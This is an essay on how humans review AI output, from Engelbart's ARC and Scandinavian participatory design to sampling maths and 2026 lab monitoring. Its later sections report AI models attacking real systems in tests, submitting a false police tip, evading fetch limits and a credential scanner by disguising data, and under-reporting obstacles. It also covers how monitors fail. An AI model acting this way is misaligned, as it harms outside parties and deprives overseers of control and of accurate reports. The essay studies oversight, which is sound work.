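| Check the agent's plan and assume that it followed it | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests may not cover the fault |
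| Skim the code or the agent's summary of its changes | A confident summary may be wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer cannot recognise a plausible mistake |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same task and trusted the result more when the agents agreed, though this helps only if they do not make the same mistakes.

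These routines grew out of daily use, as Engelbart would have wanted, but they are not necessarily good. People keep a shortcut because it saves time and nothing obviously goes wrong, and the interviews do not show how often the shortcuts failed. The developers were heavy users of agents, mostly at well-funded companies, and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that longer tasks may need more monitoring while the agent works.

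### UTOPIA and the Scandinavian tradition

Scandinavian researchers and trade unions began designing workplace computer systems together in the 1970s, an approach now called participatory design. Like Engelbart, they treated tools and working methods as one problem, but they were much more concerned with power. Pelle Ehn, a Swedish researcher who led several of the projects, explains in *Scandinavian Design* that the researchers assumed workers and managers had conflicting interests and deliberately took the workers' side.

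Ehn thought sociotechnical design, the approach that grew out of the British coal-mining study, had failed workers in Sweden. Employers controlled most of the experiments there and used them to reduce staff turnover and raise productivity. Small groups gained some control over their immediate tasks, while managers kept or strengthened their control over everything else.

Workers can be consulted about a new system and still have little influence over it, as a dispute at a railway repair shop in Örebro showed. In the mid-1970s the Swedish State Railways planned a computer system that would break repairs into tiny timed steps, down to fetching a tool and crawling into position. Managers put union representatives in the project groups, but the groups discussed technical details and never how the shop should plan its work. After two years the union set up its own inquiry with help from Ehn's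 research team, and demanded that the project stop until the two sides had agreed on how to design and use such a system. Repair workers then produced an alternative in which everyone learned every task and teams planned their own work.

The tutors in Germany had no such conflict with their lecturer, but they too could comment on a system and could not decide what happened to it. The repair workers gained influence because they had a union, their own investigation and, from 1977, a law that required employers to negotiate before major changes. Even under that law, the employer made the final decision if negotiations failed.

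The best-known Scandinavian project is UTOPIA, which began in 1981. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union feared that computers would take over its members' jobs in newspaper production. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), a historian's account of the project, describes a group of about 15 people, funded mostly by Swedish public bodies, who set out to design computer tools that would preserve the workers' skills. Four of the researchers recall in *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues) that five union members took part.

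The project's researchers at first interviewed the graphic workers and drew diagrams of present and future systems, but got little useful response. Ehn (1992) recalls in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that things improved when the two groups spent time learning about each other's work, visited other workplaces together and started using mock-ups. Workers laid out pages with paper menus and wooden mice, which let them show what they knew instead of describing it.

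One mock-up from 1982 was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". Such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories. The researchers knew they were technically possible, but the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded the typographers of the proofing machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could imagine printing a page and checking it at their desks, and they knew what that would be useful for.

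The group also used a set of cards to try out different ways of organising the work, so it designed jobs along with tools. Before anyone writes software, reviewers of AI output could similarly take printed examples of real outputs, good and bad, and try out who checks what, in which order and with what information. This would also reveal disagreements about what counts as a fault, whereas the tutors discovered such disagreements only once they were doing the job.

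UTOPIA's software had a similar fate to NLS. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested the image-processing part, but the supplier ran short of money and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in images. Ehn also describes rivalry between graphic workers and journalists over who would do which jobs on the new systems. The project's methods lasted longer. Bødker and colleagues consider them more important than the pilot system, and working with users and prototypes early has since become common advice in software design.

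The workers also gained some bargaining power. In 1983 the project published a list of what workers should demand of new technology, and unions used it in negotiations. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. Little of that difference was due to UTOPIA, since Swedish unions were unusually strong and an allied party was in government for much of the period.

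### Which parts of an AI system reviewers can change

UTOPIA's members designed new tools, but most organisations that review AI output buy the underlying model from someone else. Bødker and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in a later project with Denmark's labour inspectorate, where staff adapted standard software to their own needs. Besides local fixes, the inspectorate needed an overall plan to keep the adapted systems consistent. Staff sometimes struggled to get time away from their normal duties to take part.

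*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Aarhus University, applies the Scandinavian approach to AI. The group accepts that training a large general-purpose model costs too much for any workplace to take part, and concentrates on the systems that people build on top of such models. It also cites research finding that most participation in AI projects comes late, after developers have made the main design decisions.

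At this level, a review team can still influence such things as the system prompt, the examples used to adapt the model, the information shown beside each output and the rules for stopping the system. It can also write its own definition of a fault. When Anoki changed the models that generate its adverts, its reviewers kept answering the same six questions, so the work put into those questions carried over to each new model.

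## Human review as AI output and ability increase

A review team can rewrite its checklist and redesign its software, but its working hours are limited. An AI system can double its output while the team stays the same size, and a newer model may do work that the reviewers don't understand well enough to judge.

AI output that is too plentiful to review calls for a different remedy from output that is too difficult to review. If software drafts more letters than a law firm's solicitors can read, the firm can hire more solicitors or have them read a sample. But if the software drafts an argument in a field of law that none of them knows, hiring more solicitors with the same training won't help.

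The firm can find out which problem it has by giving its reviewers a few letters with known faults and as much time as they want. If the reviewers find the faults, they were probably short of time in their normal work. If they still miss the faults, they lack the knowledge or tools to recognise them.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose an AI system produces a batch of outputs, k of which are faulty. Reviewers pick outputs at random and read a share c of the batch, which is their coverage. When they read a faulty output, they see that it is faulty with probability d, their recognition rate. They therefore catch any given fault with probability cd and miss it with probability 1 − cd. If each judgment is independent of the others, they miss all k faults with probability (1 − cd)^k, so the chance that they catch at least one is:

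1 − (1 − cd)^k

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | Coverage (c) | Recognition rate (d) | Faulty outputs (k) | Chance of catching at least one | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 20 | 46% | 3% |
| Output and faults double, same staff | 2.5% | 60% | 40 | 45% | 1.5% |
| The recognition rate then halves | 2.5% | 30% | 40 | 26% | 0.75% |
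| Output doubles, but faults stay at 20 | 2.5% | 60% | 20 | 26% | 1.5% |

At the starting point, the reviewers have a 3 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.6) of catching any given fault. The chance that they miss all 20 is about 54 per cent (0.97^20), so the chance that they catch at least one is about 46 per cent.

When output doubles, the same staff read the same number of outputs, so the share they review halves. But there are also twice as many faults, so the reviewers find about as many as before. A manager who checks only whether they are still finding problems would not notice that the number of faults getting through has doubled, from about 19 to about 39.

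Whether this matters depends on the kind of fault. If every faulty letter has the same wrong unit because of one error in the system's instructions, catching one letter may be enough to get them all fixed. If each fault harms a different patient, the hospital should care about the share that reviewers catch. The chance of catching a single disastrous fault is cd, which falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent when output doubles.

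The last row describes a more reliable model, which produces twice as much work with the same number of faults. About as many faults get through review as at the starting point, but the chance that reviewers find at least one fault drops to 26 per cent. The system does no more harm than before, but the people responsible for it learn about its faults more slowly.

A recognition rate can fall because faults become rarer, because reviewers trust the system too readily or because they are out of practice. Since the formula multiplies c by d, reviewers can make up for a halved recognition rate by reading twice as many outputs. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 faults, they must read 23 per cent of the outputs if d is 60 per cent, and 46 per cent if d is 30 per cent. Reading more doesn't help them find a kind of fault they can't recognise at all.

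That possibility also undermines the assumption that judgments are independent. Suppose reviewers have a recognition rate of 60 per cent because they always spot six kinds of fault out of ten and never spot the other four. If all 20 faults in a batch are of one kind, and each kind is equally likely, the chance of catching at least one falls from 46 per cent to 38. Reviewers who trained together, or who use the same AI aid, may well miss the same kinds of fault.

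### A company that doubled its code output

Software companies already face the first pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer got into the company's code.

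They reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any review by another person | 89% | 68% |
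| Share with a review that included a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled. But the number without one rose roughly ninefold, because there were many more pull requests and a larger share of them went through with only automated review or none.

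Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. However, the typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so careful reading should have taken longer.

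Two measures gave no sign that more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but they warn that both measures miss defects nobody has noticed, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

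The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, or the damage may not yet have come to light. The study cannot separate these explanations. Code review also spreads knowledge around a team, and a revert rate would not show whether that had been lost. The company was unusually well placed to succeed, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, where the tools worked best.

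Reviewers apparently had less attention to give to each change, but they gave AI code at least as much as other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took some 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance.

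*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, much as they had in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

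### What laboratories leave to monitors

AI laboratories have to monitor far more activity than people could read. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

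Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The agent found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the gap while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

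At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million and 77 years to read the 9.2 million. Without automated review, Anthropic could only have sampled the transcripts, and a sample would almost certainly have missed the four incidents.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that monitor the company's internal use of its models before human staff respond. Probes first check a model's internal activity for warning signs. A second model then reviews the behaviour, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR nevertheless reported gaps in the company's monitoring.

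Some monitors act while the model is still working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that leaves more for the user to decide. It can pause a session and prompt the user to examine it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is on the loop until the monitor pauses the session, and then in the loop because the work cannot resume without them.

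OpenAI built this monitor after a model designed to work alone for long periods kept finding ways around restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential, so the model split the credential into pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. A person approving one step at a time might have allowed every step, so the new monitor looks at the whole sequence.

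When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. It did no harm partly because of luck, so a reviewer who graded incidents only by their damage would learn too little from it.

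Other unwanted actions reached the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

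Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Review after the fact could help Anthropic prevent another, but it could not stop this one from reaching the police. If someone might act on a form, it needs a check before the model submits it.

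Human responders also depend on what a model reports about its own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) found that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as the previous model, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions. But some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed skimmed the agent's summary, and a reviewer who does that would have no reason to look for a missing file that the summary doesn't mention.

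### When the work itself is hard to judge

The security incidents also presented the second pressure. They came from only seven test runs, few enough for people to study closely, although each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In July Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning.

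By September Anthropic had changed its view, and it now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried them most, from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, unless that evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic regrets having relied on the models' own account of what they believed.

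The researchers needed a tool for rerunning the model and a routine for deciding what to change each time, because rereading the transcript would probably not have settled the question. Engelbart would have recognised the task as one that neither a person nor a tool could do alone.

An AI monitor may have the same difficulty as a person. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

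Some difficult work is easy to check. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, the reviewer has to confirm only that the theorem is the right one. Tests can partly check ordinary software in the same way. But no such check exists for whether a model acted recklessly or whether a treatment plan suits a patient, so an organisation has to decide how to use its people to review these questions.

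### Reading every output

A person whose benefit claim or cancer scan an AI system has assessed may reasonably want a human to look at it. Reviewing only a sample of cases doesn't help people whose cases fall outside it. For a small number of serious decisions, having humans review every case is feasible and easy to explain, and it doesn't rely on a monitor to pick the right cases. The EU's planned rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is an example.

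Reviewing every output can be worthwhile even when people have to hurry. Suppose a team has time to read 5 per cent of outputs carefully, at 20 minutes each, and recognises 60 per cent of the faults it reads. It catches 3 per cent of all faults. In the same time, it could spend one minute on every output, and it would catch more faults if it recognised more than 3 per cent of them at that speed. Many faults, such as a letter addressed to the wrong patient, are obvious at a glance.

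But a quick reading catches mainly obvious faults, and everyone else may treat the reviewer's approval as a guarantee against the subtle ones too. The software company's records would show the same silent approval whether the reviewer had spent an hour or ten seconds on the code. Reading everything also limits output. An organisation can choose to run its AI system only as fast as its staff can read, but then it gives up some of the savings for which it bought the system.

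### Sampling and escalation

A monitor can direct reviewers to the outputs most likely to be faulty. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. Reviewers have time to read 50, and they catch 60% of the faulty outputs they read. If they choose the 50 at random, they read one faulty output on average and catch 0.6. If a monitor picks the 50 and includes 10 of the faulty ones, they catch 6 on average.

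Reviewers may even recognise more faults than before, because people miss fewer faults when faults are common. One in five of the escalated outputs is faulty, compared with one in fifty in the whole batch. This advantage disappears if the monitor raises too many false alarms. The first version of OpenAI's session-pausing monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

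Reviewers now have no chance of seeing the other 10 faults. To find out what the monitor misses, the team has to read some of the outputs it passed. If reviewers spend 10 of their 50 readings on randomly chosen unflagged outputs, they will catch a missed fault about once in every 16 batches. This sample prevents very little harm directly, but over months it lets the team estimate how much the monitor misses.

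In the opinion piece *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Bhasker (2026) makes a broader objection to escalation, comparing today's reviewers to office workers who once turned from one screen to another to copy data between systems that could not communicate. Reviewers also do what the systems cannot, but they now get the ambiguous and risky cases, often under time pressure, outside their own field and with only a summary of what the system saw. Bhasker argues that escalation moves errors to the point where they do most damage, rather than removing them, and gives them the "false legitimacy of human judgement".

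Bhasker offers no measurements. An organisation can fix some of these problems. A monitor can pause the work to give the reviewer time, though this causes delay, and review software can show the full record beside the summary. The lack of ordinary cases is harder to fix. Someone who sees only what a monitor has flagged may forget what normal output looks like and so have little to compare the strange cases with.

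### Reviewing with help from AI

An AI system can explain an unfamiliar output to a reviewer, point out possible faults or argue against the output. Developers already use AI in this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found that 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and between 39 and 46 per cent used it to produce review comments with a person involved. One per cent had no experience of AI in code review.

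Developers who used AI review still had difficulties from having too much to review, so the study does not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. The interviews suggest that the growing number of pull requests may have led them to try AI.

Few controlled experiments address the separate question of whether AI help lets people judge work that they could not judge alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two AI debaters with access to the text argued for different answers and could support them with quotations. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after following a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

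That is a large gain, but the experiment differs from real review in two ways. First, the judges were not given the story and could have answered many of the questions by reading it, whereas a reviewer of advanced research may have the whole text and still not understand it. Second, one of the two debaters always argued for the right answer, so the judges always heard the case for it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters to test whether hearing both sides helps judges choose the right answer. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most commercial review tools, like the single adviser, present only one side.

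In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs written by AI. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They improved the results mainly by rejecting false alarms rather than by finding bugs the model had missed.

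All three experiments used models much weaker than today's, or none at all. Stronger models may explain difficult work better, but they may also argue more convincingly for wrong answers, as when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors.

The main risk of AI assistance is that reviewers stop judging the work independently. The advert reviewers at Anoki marked far more scenes as faulty when they saw an AI's findings, and the radiologists did much worse at reading mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the *Level Up!* survey, 89 per cent of developers said they checked whether AI comments on code were valid. This is a good habit, but it covers only the lines the AI mentioned, and a reviewer who begins with those comments may never examine the rest.

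An organisation can measure this risk by planting some faults that the AI aid usually detects and some that it usually misses. If reviewers with the aid find more of the first kind and fewer of the second than they do without it, they have begun to search where the AI directs them. An overall average could hide this change, because the gain on common faults might outweigh the loss on rare and serious ones.

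### Setting rules and auditing

People can also have automated monitors check most outputs, and spend their own time deciding what counts as a fault, which actions need permission and when the AI must stop. A rule against deleting certain files takes the same time to write whether it covers a thousand actions or a million. Audits then test whether the rules and monitors work.

He and his colleagues recommend something like this for software companies. They want managers to set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, decide in advance which changes can skip it, and track the code that people no longer look at. The company they studied had set a target only for output, so the number it watched most closely did not show that review was getting thinner.

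People who write rules can learn from failures and improve the whole system at once. After the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training, built the monitor that follows whole sequences and gave users a better view of long sessions. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in actual use. OpenAI changed both its tools and its working methods after using the system itself, much as Engelbart's laboratory did. It has since begun to publish such failures so that other developers can learn from them too, starting with six reports that accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

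But rules and tests cover only what someone has thought of. Before the security incidents, Anthropic had never given its models an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain. The outside audit helped in an unplanned way, because preparing records for METR exposed the transcripts that the first search had missed.

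Organisations may also say they are "moving people to auditing" when those people are only reading less. In the public code repositories, human review falls as automation increases, and the data do not show whether the time saved went into audits or into producing more code. An organisation that moves people to auditing should be able to name the auditors, the hours they have and what they examined last month.

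Auditors also need to be able to recognise a bad output, and later auditors, like Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators, may never have learned how. As a precaution, everyone who sets rules or audits monitors could also review a random sample of ordinary outputs each week, without seeing the monitor's verdict first. This would keep them in practice, and the sample could serve as the check on what the monitor misses.

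## Whether the precedent holds for AI oversight

Anyone who wants to use ARC as a precedent for AI oversight has to build the argument from the laboratory's record and from later research. The argument needs five premises:

1. ARC's tools and routines shaped each other.
2. This mutual shaping produced ARC's results, which talent, money or new hardware alone would not have done.
3. Reviewing AI also depends on how well people, tools and methods fit together.
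4. Reviewers and their routines can adapt fast enough to keep up with the AI.
5. The people who build an AI system can help to design its oversight without making that oversight less independent.

An organisation might have good reasons to develop review tools and routines together even if ARC's history proved nothing. But it would be trying a new idea, and could not cite ARC as a place where the idea had worked.

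### Did ARC's tools and routines shape each other?

ARC's use of outlines is a good example. Engelbart and English report that some years before 1968 the group began, as an experiment, breaking everything it wrote into numbered statements arranged in levels. Because files now had a regular structure, the programmers could add commands for collapsing and expanding them. Skilled users came to change their view of a file several times in a few seconds. People usually disliked reading text in this form at first but later preferred it. The new commands gave people a reason to use the format more widely, and the group extended it to its programming.

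A sceptic could answer that Engelbart planned all this. He chose outlines with cross-references because he believed that concepts form networks, so perhaps his theory shaped the software and the software shaped the staff's habits, with little influence in the other direction.

But ARC also built equipment before anyone knew how best to use it. In one meeting room, twenty people could watch six displays while one of them controlled the system, and Engelbart and English were waiting to see what conventions would develop. ARC later changed its command language because outside users complained. Engelbart's theory does not explain these changes, so this premise is fairly safe.

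### Did co-evolution produce ARC's results?

ARC had advantages that had little to do with its method. In 1968 its staff had a time-sharing computer to themselves, several sponsors and an exceptional engineer, Bill English. Clever people with equipment that almost nobody else has will probably invent something, whatever their routines. The mouse is evidence of this, because it owed little to years of adjusting tools and habits to each other.

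Talent and money explain some of ARC's other inventions less well. Linked bug reports and commands for changing the view of a file are useful to a team that keeps all its work in shared files. An equally clever group that worked on paper would have had little reason to invent them.

The sale of NLS provides some further evidence. Engelbart discussed it in *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and the Aerospace Industry*, a 1999 talk to an aerospace industry consortium at MIT. He recalled that moving to Tymshare, a commercial company, "clamped the research down" because its managers told him not to get involved with customers, who would "just want things". The software survived the sale, but its developers lost their close contact with users. Tymshare also moved the team to commercial work, which would have slowed the research anyway.

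Co-evolution probably explains more about the kinds of things ARC invented than about how good they were. A review team that copied ARC's practices without comparable people or funding might benefit much less. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that co-evolution contributed to ARC's results by an unknown amount.

### Does reviewing AI depend on fit?

How an organisation arranges review can change the results. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a session where cancer was common than they had missed among the same cases in their normal work. The German tutors got better software but still doubted that their reviews achieved anything, because the assistant rarely changed in response to them.

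In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of research on human-AI collaboration, Tong (2026) reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgment and decision tasks, but tend to do better together at creating content and formulating problems. Checking an AI system's output is mostly judgment. If people make the checking worse, Engelbart's precedent may not matter, and an employer should perhaps let one AI check another rather than spend months fitting reviewers to software.

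However, an AI checker can make the same mistake as the system it checks, as Anthropic found when its monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. Tong also attributes the poor results partly to people trusting the AI too much or too little and losing skills. A better arrangement might reduce these problems, so the finding is also a reason to look for one.

Organisations that keep people in the checking process should test whether they add anything by comparing reviewers who use an AI aid with the aid alone. The evidence supports the premise that the fit between tools and working methods matters, but it does not show that reviewers and toolmakers working together find a better fit than a competent designer would find without them.

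### From commands to agents

An NLS user who wanted to delete a word typed "DW" and pointed at the word, and the system deleted it. Engelbart and English noted that NLS did not answer questions. If something odd happened, someone had given the wrong command or the program had a bug. An AI agent is given a goal and chooses its own actions, so an odd result may also come from the agent's choice, such as splitting up an access credential to get it past a scanner. A reviewer then has to work out why the agent did this and whether it would do it again.

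The system under review can also change in response to the reviewers. If a company trains its AI on their corrections, the AI may get better at the job, or only better at producing work in which those reviewers find nothing wrong. NLS did not learn which errors ARC's staff overlooked. The AI is then a third changing system, alongside Engelbart's tool system and human system. Reviewers could adapt so closely to the patterns in one version's work that they miss the faults of the next.

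Reviewers also have a different aim from ARC's programmers, who wanted to get more of their own work done. Reviewers look for faults in work they didn't do, and a tool that speeds them up may only make them miss more.

This also weakens bootstrapping, because a better tool for finding faults helps its makers only if they use it on their own work. Some makers could. For example, the researchers in the tutor study built their review software with an AI programming tool and had to check what it wrote.

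Engelbart briefly discussed intelligent agents in his 1999 talk, calling them "inevitable" and saying they were beginning to arrive. He compared having them to having "a whole crew of slaves", and thought it unrealistic to imagine them helping only with things like spell-checking. He said people could "learn how to steer and guide" them, which would take skill but would "boost your power a lot". He did not discuss how to check an agent's work, or what to do if an agent ignored its instructions.

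Earlier in the talk, he had complained about artificial intelligence researchers of the 1970s who promised computers so clever that their users would not have to learn anything. He said that this promise and the fashion for office automation had pushed him "right off the research map". His remarks on agents fit this complaint, because he still expected people to need training. They support the idea that working with agents is a skill, but do not show that he foresaw the problem of overseeing them.

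### Can reviewers adapt fast enough?

ARC decided when to change NLS, and no supplier could force a new version on it. By 1968 the group had spent five years developing its display system, working on three earlier computers along the way. A review team today, by contrast, may hear about a new model only when the supplier announces it.

Engelbart was still warning his MIT audience in 1999 that changing an organisation takes "a lot longer than the change in that technology".

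Suppose reviewers need six weeks to become fully competent with each new model, and a new one arrives every 12 weeks. They are then less than fully competent half the time. That would fall to a quarter of the time if they learned in three weeks or if the supplier released a model every 24 weeks. If models arrive every six weeks, the reviewers are never fully competent with the current one. The example unrealistically assumes that every new model is an equally large change, but it shows that reviewers' competence depends on how long they take to learn relative to the time between releases.

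Engelbart's remedy was to help people change faster. He recommended "outposts", groups that try advanced tools and methods before the rest of an organisation. He wanted them to do part of the organisation's real work rather than sit apart in a "glass bowl". A review team could give two members early access to the next model to find its typical faults and prepare training for their colleagues. But they can only train colleagues to recognise the faults they have found, and the most important ones may take months to appear.

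In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to discuss slowing the development of their tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

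*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In Engelbart's terms, this would come close to holding back the tool system until the human system caught up. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company did not.

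They suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower scores. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The figures below are for OpenAI's models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

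| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Someone who reviewed GPT-4o's work and then o3's would have faced a much more capable system, even though the loss had hardly changed.

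Kaplan proposes three measures to replace a single cap: a model's capability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would be better guides to the risk, but none directly measures whether human reviewers can still recognise a fault. A limit set "relative to people" would also require testing people.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe another problem. Companies held back by a limit would go on discovering better training methods. If the limit was later relaxed, they could use all these discoveries at once, and reviewers would face a sudden jump after a quiet period. A company could also cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so had infinite perplexity, though auditors would easily notice. Larsen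 and colleagues still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it.

Others think much more time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

So far companies have slowed down only a little. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. It is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait gives people time to examine the model, but it ends after 14 days whether or not they have learned to oversee it.

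Review teams cannot assume they will adapt fast enough. They have a better chance if they can decide when to switch models, and many can until the supplier withdraws the old one.

### Can builders help without weakening independence?

At ARC the same people built the system, used it and judged it. This let them change things quickly but left few people to tell them they were wrong. An organisation that oversees AI can split these jobs among different people.

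| Oversight team | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Builder-led: the developers design and run the review | They know the system and can change it quickly | They decide what others learn about their mistakes |
| Separate: outsiders design and run the review | They have less reason to want a good result | They may lack access, and cannot change the system or its tools |
| Mixed: developers build the tools with outsiders, who make the judgments | It combines knowledge of the system with some distance from it | The outsiders may need the developers' permission to see or publish evidence |

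Amodei has acknowledged the weakness of having AI developers report on their own models. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) discusses this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

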